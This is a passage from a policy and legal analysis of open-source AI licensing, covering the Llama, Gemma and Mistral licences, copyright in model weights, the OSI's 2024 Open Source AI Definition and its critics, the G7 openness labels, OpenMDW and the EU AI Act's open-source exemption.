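The table compares the Llama 4 licence with the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition. The verdicts in the last column assume that weights can count as software, which is debatable.

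| Criterion | What the Llama 4 licence does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free redistribution | Allows it without royalty, but not for the companies and EU residents it excludes | Partly |
| 2. Source code | Covers weights and code, but not training data | Disputed |
| 3. Derived works | Lets licensees modify the model and distribute the result | Yes, for licensees |
| 4. Integrity of the author's source code | Requires Meta's own name on modified versions, whereas the definition lets an author ask for a different name | Doubtful |
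| 5. No discrimination against persons or groups | Excludes companies above the user limit and, for multimodal models, people and companies in the EU | No |
| 6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour | Bans military use, critical infrastructure and other fields | No |
| 7. Distribution of the licence | Makes recipients above the user limit get a further licence from Meta | No |
| 8. No tie to a product | Waives the user limit for those who receive Llama inside a finished product, so rights depend on the packaging | Doubtful |
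| 9. No restriction on other software | Extends the naming duty to separate models trained on Llama's outputs | Doubtful |
| 10. Technological neutrality | Lets users accept by clicking or simply by using the model | Yes |

The user limit, the EU exclusion and the use policy clearly fail the Open Source Definition. The doubtful cases matter less. Criterion 9, for instance, covers software distributed with the licensed program, which a model trained on Llama's outputs usually would not be. Meta could drop the naming duties and the licence still would not be open source. Ending the ban on training other models did not make it open source either, though it made Llama much more useful to developers.

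The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected within days of the Llama 2 release. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed wider access to powerful AI but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It asked Meta to correct its claim that the model was open source. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* quotes a similar message from EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind GPT-J. EleutherAI praised Meta for its most permissive licence yet but accused it of spreading misinformation about that licence.

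Meta kept using the term "open source". After Llama 3.1, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a sharper post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, asking readers to press Zuckerberg and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, to change the licence. The Free Software Foundation had reached a similar view of the Llama 3.1 licence. When Llama 4 came out, a commenter on the OSI's forum objected that it shut out Europeans altogether.

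In October 2024 the OSI adopted a separate definition for AI systems. The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Llama did not meet this definition either. Meta replied that open source AI had no single definition, and that definitions written for software did not capture the complexity of modern models.

Meta has a point about criterion 2, since experts with no stake in Llama also disagree about what the source of a model is. However, the OSI's main complaint was about criteria 5 and 6, which concern who may use a work and for what. These apply to a model as easily as to a database, so the OSI said it did not need its new AI definition to judge Llama.

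Meta describes Llama's licence more carefully in its FAQ than in its announcements. It answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license". This is accurate, and more useful to developers than the label "open source", which would reasonably lead them to assume that they don't need to check how big their company is or where it has its head office.

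### Gemma, Mistral and image models

Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024 and called them "open models", not open source. It allowed companies of any size to use them and claimed no rights in the text they produced. But it prohibited a list of uses and required anyone who passed the models on to impose the same limits. It also treated a model trained to imitate Gemma as a derivative of Gemma. Google reserved the right to restrict use, "remotely or otherwise", where it believed someone was breaking the terms, though it had no obvious way to do this for copies on other people's computers.

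Google has since dropped this approach and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026, but older versions remain under the old terms. Chae and colleagues found 17 Gemma models with the separate use policy among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

The French company Mistral used different licences for different models. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, and the larger Mixtral under the same licence that December. In February 2024 it offered Mistral Large, then its best model, only through its API and partners. In May it released the weights of Codestral, a model for writing code, for testing but not for commercial production. Mistral Large 2 came out in July under a licence for research and non-commercial use, with a separate paid licence for businesses.

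Mistral could show its abilities by giving away smaller models, and charge for the ones companies most wanted. It relaxed this approach in December 2025, when it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

In August 2024 the German start-up Black Forest Labs released the image generator FLUX.1 in three versions. The fastest, "schnell", had an Apache 2.0 licence. The "dev" version had downloadable weights under a non-commercial licence, and the best version, "pro", was available only through an API. People could accurately describe FLUX.1 as open source, non-commercial or closed, depending on which version they meant.

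Stability AI had published the first Stable Diffusion under a RAIL licence, but in 2024 it based the licence terms for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on revenue. Individuals and companies with annual revenue below one million dollars could use the model commercially for free, and larger companies needed a paid licence. Artists could use the images they made, but Stability, like Meta with Llama 2, banned using the model's outputs to create or improve other foundational models.

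### Whether anyone owns the weights

These licences have little force as copyright licences if the developer has no copyright in the weights. A copyright owner can permit copying on conditions and sue for infringement if someone copies without meeting them. A US appeals court confirmed in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that open-source licences can work this way.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think model weights probably have no copyright. Their first reason is that US law requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to an artist, because the machine determines how the request is carried out. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of individual numbers.

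They also argue that weights are functional. US copyright does not protect a procedure, process or method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn an input into an output.

Courts protect compiled programs by copyright, even though these, like weights, are long strings of numbers that people cannot read. An appeals court held this in 1983, when Apple sued a company that had copied its software. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiled program translates something a programmer wrote, while weights do not translate any human text. This seems right for a model trained on text scraped from the web. It is less clear for the later stages of training, when staff may write thousands of example answers to give the model a particular manner. The company would probably own the examples, but it would still have to show that its writing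 survives in the weights.

A developer might claim instead that the weights contain its own collection of training data, since copyright can protect a collection if someone chose or arranged its contents creatively. Henderson and Lemley do not consider "everything available for scraping on the internet" a creative choice, and the United States does not protect databases merely because they were expensive to build. The claim would also help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their work.

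The software that runs the model probably does have copyright. This doesn't help the developer much, since other programs can load the same weights.

European law might give a different answer, because the EU has a special database right that protects investment in a collection even if no creativity went into it. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi suggest in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) that this right could cover weights as a database of numbers. But the EU's top court ruled in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that the right protects investment in obtaining existing data, not in creating new data, and training a model looks more like creating data.

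In 2026 Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and they also thought protection unlikely. In March 2025 the US appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to have copyright, which supports part of Henderson and Lemley's case. But the work was a picture that the applicant credited entirely to a machine, whereas people make many decisions when they train a model.

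### What a contract can still do

Even without copyright, a developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to show that the user had agreed to one. Most US courts enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them. Meta is in a good position because people who download Llama from its official pages must click to accept the licence. A use policy that users never see is much harder to enforce. Chae and colleagues found a reference to a use policy for only 106 of the 500 most downloaded models, and Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models appears in neither the model descriptions nor the licences.

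Federal copyright law can also block a contract claim. It overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and US courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold a telephone directory on disc with terms that banned commercial use. The court enforced the terms even though the listings had no copyright, reasoning that a contract affects only the parties to it. The ruling is encouraging for developers of models licensed only for non-commercial use, since copyright may not protect model weights either.

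Other courts have ruled the opposite way. Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected its case because it amounted to a claim over copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected its users' public posts. X did not own the posts either, and Alsup thought the company was trying to set up a private copyright system through terms imposed on millions of people.

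The result could therefore depend on where the lawsuit is filed. The Llama licence requires users to bring disputes to California's courts, so the main question would be whether judges there follow Alsup. Henderson and Lemley say only that the federal appeals court covering California "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach.

They also think bans on training competing models are the restrictions least likely to survive in court. Such bans come close to claiming ownership of the outputs, may break antitrust law, and are awkward for companies that defend their own use of other people's writing as fair. A ban on commercial use is more likely to survive where courts follow *ProCD*, because it is similar to asking businesses to pay.

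Bans on harmful conduct probably have the best chance of holding up in court. A rule against impersonating a real person, for example, protects that person's privacy and reputation, which copyright is not meant to do. Even these bans might fail if a court extended Alsup's reasoning far enough. Henderson and Lemley do not discuss Meta's user limit in this way. The limit resembles a demand for payment, but Meta may refuse a licence at any price, so it looks more like a way to exclude competitors.

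A developer that won in court would still have to prove damages, and it is hard to say how much money Meta loses when someone uses its free model to write spam.

### When the weights reach someone else

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Suppose Anna accepts the Llama licence, downloads the weights and posts them on another site without the licence. Ben finds them there and uses them to build targeting software for an army. Meta could sue Anna for breaking the licence, which requires her to pass on a copy of it. Under the licence, anyone who uses the model accepts its terms, but Ben has never seen it and so hasn't agreed to it. Meta could still sue him for copying the weights without permission if it has copyright in them, but otherwise it probably has no claim against him.

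People often use models without seeing the original licence terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that some websites let visitors use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms. The leak of the first LLaMA was an extreme case, because most people who got the weights had never dealt with Meta. Meta relied on copyright law in its takedown notices but never tested in court whether it had a copyright to enforce.

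The same problem affects open-source licences. Someone who ignored Apache 2.0's rules on notices might face no penalty. Users who only want to run the model would lose nothing, because without copyright they would not need permission to copy it, and the patent licence would still be useful. Copyleft licences would be weakened more, because they rely on copyright to make people share their changes. Henderson and Lemley, who dislike many of the restrictions in AI licences, regret this consequence.

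Laws against hacking or breaking digital locks may not help developers enforce their restrictions. Meta's use policy, for instance, forbids removing Llama's safety measures, which people often do by fine-tuning. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people do not break the federal hacking law merely by misusing something they are allowed to access, and Meta gives its users the entire model. The Copyright Office also said in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards does not count as breaking a lock under copyright law.

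As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. People have used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, a use the licences would almost always forbid. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued some of the websites involved, but the companies that had published the models did not. Meta's licence also bans military use, and Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military projects used Llama anyway.

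Cost and the difficulty of finding offenders explain part of this. AI companies also have reasons to avoid a test case. They collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it, so a ruling that made online terms easier to enforce could hurt them more than it helped. If they lost, the ruling would expose the restrictions as weak.

Even a licence that has not been tested in court probably deters established companies. A large European manufacturer is unlikely to build a product on Llama 4 on the chance that Meta would lose a lawsuit.

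Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than depend on company licences. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, uses some of each approach. It requires developers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden marks in their output and to bind licensees by contract to keep this feature. A developer that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If weights have no copyright, revoking the licence might achieve little by itself, but the Act also orders the licensee to stop using the system, whether or not the developer owns the weights.

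## The 2024 definition of open source AI and its critics

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) could rely on the anti-discrimination rules in its 1998 Open Source Definition when it told Meta that the Llama licence was not open source. But it had no settled answer to what a developer must publish, besides a suitable licence, for a model to count as open source. Criterion 2 of the definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing the program. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody could say clearly what that form was for an AI system, so the OSI offered to find out.

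### What a programmer would change

Programmers can change ordinary software by editing its source code. If a payroll program calculates a tax wrongly, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and compiles the program again.

Suppose instead that a medical chatbot recommends an outdated dose of a drug. No line of code contains the dose. The chatbot's owner could fine-tune the weights on correct answers, which is cheap and requires little besides the weights. Or the owner could remove the outdated documents from the training data and train the model again, which requires all the data and code and might cost millions of dollars. Developers mostly fine-tune, although only retraining removes the cause of the mistake. Both the weights and the data can therefore be argued to be the preferred form for modifying the model.

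The OSI spent about two years on this problem, with more than 100 participants from 27 countries. Volunteer groups examined existing AI systems part by part and concluded that the code for training a model and processing its data mattered more than the data themselves for modifying the system. The OSI has since held that training data are important for studying a model but are not necessarily what people use to change one.

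The volunteers' ranking is a little surprising, because retraining a model from scratch requires the data as much as the code. It makes more sense if they were thinking of developers who apply a published method to their own data.

### What version 1.0 requires

The OSI's board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The developer has to publish three things:

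- The weights, under terms that the OSI has approved. The text mentions checkpoints from the middle of training only as an example of what this might include.
- The complete code for preparing the data and for training, testing and running the system, under OSI-approved licences.
- "Data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

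Under the OSI's definition, a company may call its weights "open source weights" only if it also supplies the code used to derive them and information about the training data. A company that releases weights under Apache 2.0 and keeps everything else private has used an open-source licence, but the OSI would not consider the model open source.

The definition refers to "terms" for weights rather than licences because the OSI did not know whether weights are covered by copyright or need a licence. The OSI still expects the developer to state explicitly that anyone may use the weights.

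The FAQ sorts training data into four classes and explains what a developer owes the public for each.

| Class of data | Example | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | An openly licensed encyclopedia | The data |
| Public: anyone may look at it while it stays online | Ordinary web pages | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | A commercial news archive | Full details of where to get it |
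| Unshareable | Patients' records | A detailed description of what it is and how the developer collected it |

The main reason for accepting a description in place of data is legal. In the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, and the policy analyst Jordan Maris gave several examples. EU copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted works but not to republish them. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to publication. With a good description of those records, a second hospital could assemble similarly structured records from its own patients and train its own version. Copyright also varies between countries, and Italy claims rights over images of Michelangelo's David. Large datasets will always contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI did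 not want a model to lose its open source status because someone found one such file.

The OSI describes its data rule as stricter than the written definition. The definition requires a full description of all the data, a list of the public data and a list of data available from third parties, but it does not oblige developers to release data that they could legally share. Yet the FAQ says that developers must share open data, and counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form for modifying a system. Tracy Hinds, who chaired the OSI, told Gall (2024) the same in *The Open Source AI Definition*. Suppose a company's staff wrote 50,000 example conversations to train a chatbot, and the company owns them and could publish them. Under the FAQ it should publish them, but under the definition it could probably just describe them. The difference matters because a company's own data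 are often the part that it least wants to give away.

### Models that pass and models that fail

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before the OSI adopted it. The FAQ gives the results but not what each model lacked, which the last column adds.

| Model | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) | Pass | Nothing |
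| BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) | Would probably pass with different legal terms | Terms that allow any use |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Fail | Terms that allow any use, training code, data information |
| Mixtral (Mistral), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Fail | Training code, data information |

Neither Mixtral nor BLOOM meets the 2024 definition. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, which lets people use it as they like, but did not disclose how it trained the model. BigScience published the data and code for BLOOM, but its licence bans harmful uses.

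The OSI stressed that these results were not certifications. It reviews licences and other legal documents, not individual AI systems, just as it has never reviewed individual programs. So no official body decides whether a disputed model meets the definition, and others can only publicly dispute a company's claim that its model does.

### What researchers could do with OLMo

The Open Source Initiative's favourite example of an open source model is Ai2's OLMo. Katie Steen-James described for the initiative how researchers used each part that Ai2 had published to study how OLMo memorises and forgets new information. The checkpoints gave them copies of the model from part-way through training. With the training code and original data, they could continue training much as Ai2 had, with the added information as the main difference. They could also search the data to check that it did not already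 contain that information.

With only OLMo's final weights, researchers could have fine-tuned the model on a new fact and tested whether it remembered it. That would have shown how a finished model takes in a correction, which is a different process from learning a fact among billions of other sentences.

This is a good argument for full release but a weaker one for the OSI's definition. The experiment relied on the actual data and on intermediate checkpoints, and version 1.0 requires neither. If Ai2 had published only a careful description of its data, OLMo could still have been open source AI, but the researchers would have had to build a substitute dataset and train their own model from scratch.

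### Critics who want the data itself

Many of the complaints that followed were about this gap. Within two weeks of the release, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data and secret mechanisms (FOSS Force, 2024). The objection about mechanisms goes too far, since developers must publish all their training code, but Schneier is right that outsiders cannot inspect data they don't have. The OSI's 2025 report lists protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, among the benefits of data information. A description would tell people where the data came from, but they would need the data itself to find the planted examples.

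Besides its legal reply, the OSI says that a model trained only on open data would occupy a tiny niche, whereas its rule lets open source developers train on the same kinds of data as their proprietary rivals. It also points out that the 1998 definition never required a program to be fully reproducible, only that people have what they need to change it.

*Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the OSI's forum, calls the niche argument a straw man and says the critics are only asking for what the Open Source Definition has required for decades. Another forum post, *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, disputes the OSI's account of what developers do. It argues that they constantly select, filter and de-duplicate data before training, much as programmers edit source code before compiling it. It concludes that the data must be the preferred form for modifying a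 model, because many changes can only be made by working on the data.

I find the reply about reproducibility less convincing than the one about the law.

 

A program that nobody can rebuild bit for bit still comes with all its source code, whereas a model released with data information may come without some of its training data. The argument that requiring open data would confine open source AI to a niche has also weakened. In its 2025 report, the OSI welcomed open datasets such as EleutherAI's Common Pile. A post in *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion on a European forum for open-source law, mentions Common Corpus 2.5, which holds about 2.27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that its producer describes as public domain or permissively licensed. A developer can now train a language model on open data, though probably not one of the best.

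The Free Software Foundation took a different position in October 2024, saying that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data were free too. It accepted that there may be good moral reasons to withhold some data, such as medical records, and that people might be justified in using a non-free application trained on such data. This keeps the label strict without requiring hospitals to publish their records. But a hospital that had published everything it legally could would get the same non-free label as a company that had published nothing.

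### Brock and Perens on whether anyone needed a definition

Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK and used to sit on the OSI's board, thinks the OSI should not have written the definition. She told Gall that AI is a shifting market of many products, like "cloud" or "mobile", and that nobody had needed a definition of open source cloud. Data and software raise different legal issues, so she would define openness separately for each component. She also thought legislators would avoid a definition that its makers expected to revise.

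Hinds answered that AI systems are neither software nor data, and that the definition is meant to give developers a meaningful right to fork a system.

Brock's approach works well for choosing licences but is less helpful for deciding what to call a release that includes only some components, which is where most of the confusion arises. Legislators also needed a definition, because the EU had already written exemptions for open source AI into its AI Act.

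A year later Brock had not changed her mind. She told FOSS Force that the definition had begun to undermine the original one, and cited a Meta-sponsored report with its own definitions of open source AI and open source software. OpenUK now avoids the term "open source AI" where it can. But Meta was already calling Llama open source in 2023, so the 2024 definition is hard to blame for companies using the term as they please.

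Bruce Perens, the 1998 definition's main author, also remained opposed. He pointed out that the OSI had hoped to reduce openwashing (presenting a product as open when its terms or missing parts don't support the claim), but its own anniversary report still listed openwashing as a problem. He also said that most AI companies had not accepted the OSI as an authority. In a post, he applied the original definition to AI rather than use the 2024 one.

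Perens's main objection was that when an AI system remembers a conversation, its user becomes a contributor, and most people would rather keep their conversations private. This seems to confuse a model with a service built on it. Chatbots usually store what they remember about a user separately from the weights, and a person who runs a downloaded model can keep that store on their own computer. Using open-source software also does not oblige people to publish what they make with it, such as a letter written in a word processor.

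### Mitchell on the OSI's approval

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open Source When We Say So*, points out a requirement that most critics had missed: the 2024 definition says code must come under "OSI-approved licenses" and weights and data information under "OSI-approved terms". The 1998 definition does not mention the OSI, so anyone could compare a licence with its ten criteria and conclude that it was open source. The OSI has also refused to approve some licences that met the criteria because they duplicated existing ones, so a licence could be open source without OSI approval.

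Mitchell imagines a developer who publishes all the data, code and weights under a new licence, written for neural networks, that lets anyone do anything with them. Under the AI definition, that release would not be open source AI until the OSI approved the licence. He suspects the definition's wording may have been an accident.

The FAQ explains why the OSI wrote "terms" and not "licences", but it does not explain why the terms need the OSI's approval. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing Apache 2.0 or MIT, but the objection is stronger for those who want a licence better suited to models.

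### A standard that few popular models meet

Some critics thought the definition too lax about data, but others thought it too strict to be useful. Sam Johnston, who works on AI at the non-profit Kwaai, warned that a definition nobody could implement would let companies crowd out real open source with products falsely described as open.

*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, surveyed 68 prominent models in June 2026. Of these, 28 were closed, 20 had open-source licences and 20 had licences with restrictions. None came with everything needed to count as open source AI. IBM had published detailed documentation of its training but not the code. Meta had published scripts for fine-tuning Llama. DeepSeek went furthest, publishing some of its training code but not the whole process.

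RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they were not competitive with the models in its sample, so its result partly reflects which models it chose. Still, none of the better downloadable models in mid-2026 met the OSI's definition.

The data information requirement may be part of the reason. The OSI meant it as a compromise for developers who cannot share their data, and it does help some of them, such as hospitals. But a company that fears lawsuits from authors and publishers has almost as much reason to hide a full list of its sources as to hide the data itself.

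Maffulli and Maris argued in 2025 that a model either meets the threshold for open source or does not, and that models which fall short should be called something else. RedMonk similarly argued that if companies adopt "open weights" for models that lack data and code, "open source" would keep its meaning for software, and it might not matter that hardly any model qualified for the label.

### Graded schemes

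The Model Openness Framework gives partial credit by sorting releases into three classes. A release that only just met the OSI's definition, with full code and a description of the data, would fall roughly in the middle class. The top class is for releases like OLMo, which includes its data and checkpoints. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists other schemes of this kind, including the researcher Irene Solaiman's six-step scale from fully closed to fully open.

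Governments have since produced a scale too. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large democratic economies, adopted a "vision" with four labels. The ministers did not provide the examples in the table.

| Label | What the developer publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code and all training data, under an open-source licence | OLMo |
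| Open Source AI | The same, but with a description of any data that it is legally or technically impossible to share | A medical model trained partly on patients' records |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence | Mixtral |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use | Llama |

The ministers' text is not binding. It encourages companies that describe an AI system as open to say which components they have published and with what restrictions. One weakness is that the lowest label would cover both BLOOM and Llama, although BigScience published far more than Meta did. The Model Openness Framework handles this better because it rates completeness and licensing separately.

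The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft the G7's text over three months. It acknowledges that the G7's rule on data is stricter than its own, because the G7 excuses developers from publishing data only when sharing is impossible. The G7's rule is close to the position already set out in the OSI's FAQ.

Campaigners for a separate standard for open weights have made less progress. A European proposal, the Open Weight Definition, is still a draft.

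### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

The Model Openness Framework recommended open-source licences for code, data licences for datasets and weights, and Creative Commons licences for documentation, so one release could need three kinds of licence. Academic researchers found this complicated and asked for a single licence. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used AI programming library, responded in 2025 with OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights.

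OpenMDW lets people "deal in" everything in the release without restriction, a phrase taken from the MIT licence. It covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets, so the permission holds whichever of these turns out to protect weights. People who pass the materials on must include the licence and any notices. Unlike the Llama and Stability AI licences, it places no conditions on the model's outputs.

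The OpenMDW licence applies to whatever the developer chooses to publish and does not require the release of any particular part. A company could release only the weights under it, and the result would be an open-weight model, not open source AI.

OpenMDW-1.1 came out on 28 May 2026, and the chip maker NVIDIA adopted it for several families of models. Its one substantive change concerns lawsuits. A user who sues anyone for infringing a patent or copyright through the model loses all permissions under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 withdraws only the patent permission. Like a clause in the Llama licence, this protects developers against lawsuits from people whose work they may have trained on.

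*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) gives the licence project's own count of 12 groups of publishers using OpenMDW for 48 models or sets of models by the end of August 2026. That is far fewer than the number of models under Apache 2.0.

The Linux Foundation asked the OSI to approve version 1.1 on 13 August. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, argued on its behalf that existing licences were written for software and may not clearly cover weights and data. Pamela Chestek (2026), a lawyer, replied in the same discussion that she would not tell users version 1.1 was an acceptable open source licence. She feared they could lose their whole business for failing to perform "an impossible task". She probably meant the clause that makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights in the materials, which nobody could do for a model trained on much of the web.

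Richard Fontana of the software company Red Hat did not want the OSI to judge OpenMDW by a looser standard for "AI licences", since people could use it for ordinary software. Dolan agreed, and said that the Linux Foundation was asking the OSI to review it like any other software licence.

There was no sign by early December 2026 that the OSI had decided whether to approve OpenMDW, which is the kind of licence Mitchell had imagined. If a developer published a model's weights, code and data in full under OpenMDW, the release would fail the OSI's definition until the OSI approved the licence.

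### The OSI's consultations in 2026

By 2026 companies and politicians were arguing publicly about open-weight models, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had to explain how these differed from open source AI. In a September article for the OSI, Steen-James writes that open weights let people exercise "some freedoms, but not all, and only to a certain degree". She thinks the freedoms to study and modify a model fall short. She adds that open-weight models come with none of the other components, which is too sweeping, because DeepSeek and IBM have published some of them.

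The OSI had always expected to revise version 1.0 of the definition. OpenForum Europe, a think tank that supported the definition at its release, thought it covered the main cases but parts of the text needed more work. In October 2025 the OSI told a conference about steps towards an updated version that had been recommended to its board.

A year later the Open Source Initiative began a series of small discussion meetings on the definition's future, which its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) advertises as a way to "shape the definition". It scheduled the first for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, North Carolina, and the second for 27 October in Barcelona. Invited people from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This may make company lawyers more candid about why they withhold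 data. But outsiders cannot tell who pressed for which change, which is awkward because critics already accuse the organisation of forcing its definition through.

The OSI has not announced any change to the definition. When it published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December, its website still listed version 1.0. If the OSI revises the text, it seems most likely to start with the rule on data, since it has already helped the G7 write a stricter one.

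## What the EU AI Act counts as open source, 2024–2026

Companies can't be fined for ignoring the OSI's definition, but developers whose models count as open source under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, have fewer legal duties than their competitors. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, before the OSI adopted its definition. It has its own test for open source, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies through its AI Office.

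### The duties an open-source developer escapes

The exemption is for general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Training a model with a billion weights takes about that much. The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it under its own name, even if the company gives the model away or is based outside the EU. People who fine-tune someone else's model rarely become providers, because their own training would have to use more than a third of the original computation.

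The table lists the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, and the duties that the guidelines take from other articles.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
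| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption saves a small developer a fair amount of work. Without it, the provider must keep up-to-date documentation for the authorities on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

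According to *Recital 104*, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, the two copyright duties remain because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. EU law lets authors and publishers reserve their rights against data mining of their work, so an open-source developer needs a way to find and respect a newspaper's reservation, just as OpenAI does.

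### Why the most powerful models lose the exemption

Models with systemic risk are those whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also decide to add a model trained with less.

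A provider whose model passes the threshold can still argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on safeguards to show this, because the Commission thinks a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to keep managing. This seems especially sensible for downloadable weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

Under Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse these developers. Publishing weights may make some documentation redundant, but it does not make a capable model less dangerous and may make it more dangerous. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but this would have little effect on copies people had already downloaded.

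### Which licences qualify

To earn the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines describe four rights that the licence has to grant:

- Access: anyone can get the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.
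- Use: the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict the use of the model or charge for it.
- Modification: anyone may change the model without paying.
- Distribution: people may pass on the model, changed or unchanged, under light conditions such as crediting the author. A copyleft condition is also acceptable.

A licence does not count as open source under the Act unless it allows access, use, modification and distribution. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on distribution, and requirements for an additional licence above a certain number of users or a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

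Several companies' custom licences would therefore not qualify for the exemption. Llama 4's licence has a limit of 700 million users, the "dev" version of FLUX.1 is for non-commercial use, and Stability AI charges larger companies for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The Open Source Initiative argued in 2025 that such limits contradict the exemption's premise that open models will help research and economic growth.

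The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about bans on harmful uses. It allows a licence to exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria. BigScience's ban on harassing people with BLOOM might qualify, although it breaks criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition. Meta's ban on all military use would be harder to defend as proportionate. The Commission's guidelines are not quite consistent on this point, because the paragraph on the right of use accepts only restrictions that ensure attribution or distribution on the same terms.

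The Commission also describes open-source licensing as a form of licensing that "makes use of copyright", though copyright may not protect model weights. Refusing the exemption on this ground would be odd, since a developer who lets anyone use the weights however they like gives users at least as much freedom as a copyright licence would.

### What counts as charging for the model

Free software can be sold, but under the AI Act a developer who sells an open model loses the exemption. The Commission's guidelines count several less direct arrangements as charging too:

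- letting academics use the model for free while commercial or large-scale users pay;
- making users buy support, training or maintenance to get access;
- offering the model only on the developer's own platform, for a fee or with paid advertisements;
- requiring personal data in return for access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security.

The last item could apply to a developer who asks people to fill in a form before downloading the weights and passes their details to the sales team. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version with more features, as long as the model itself stays free. Payments between microenterprises, the smallest class of firm in EU law, do not count.

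Recital 103 is stricter about support than the guidelines. It denies the exemption to components that a company monetises through "technical support or other services", and makes no exception for optional services. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. If the Court followed the recital literally, a company that gave away its weights and made its money from support contracts could lose the exemption.

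### A small model under Apache 2.0

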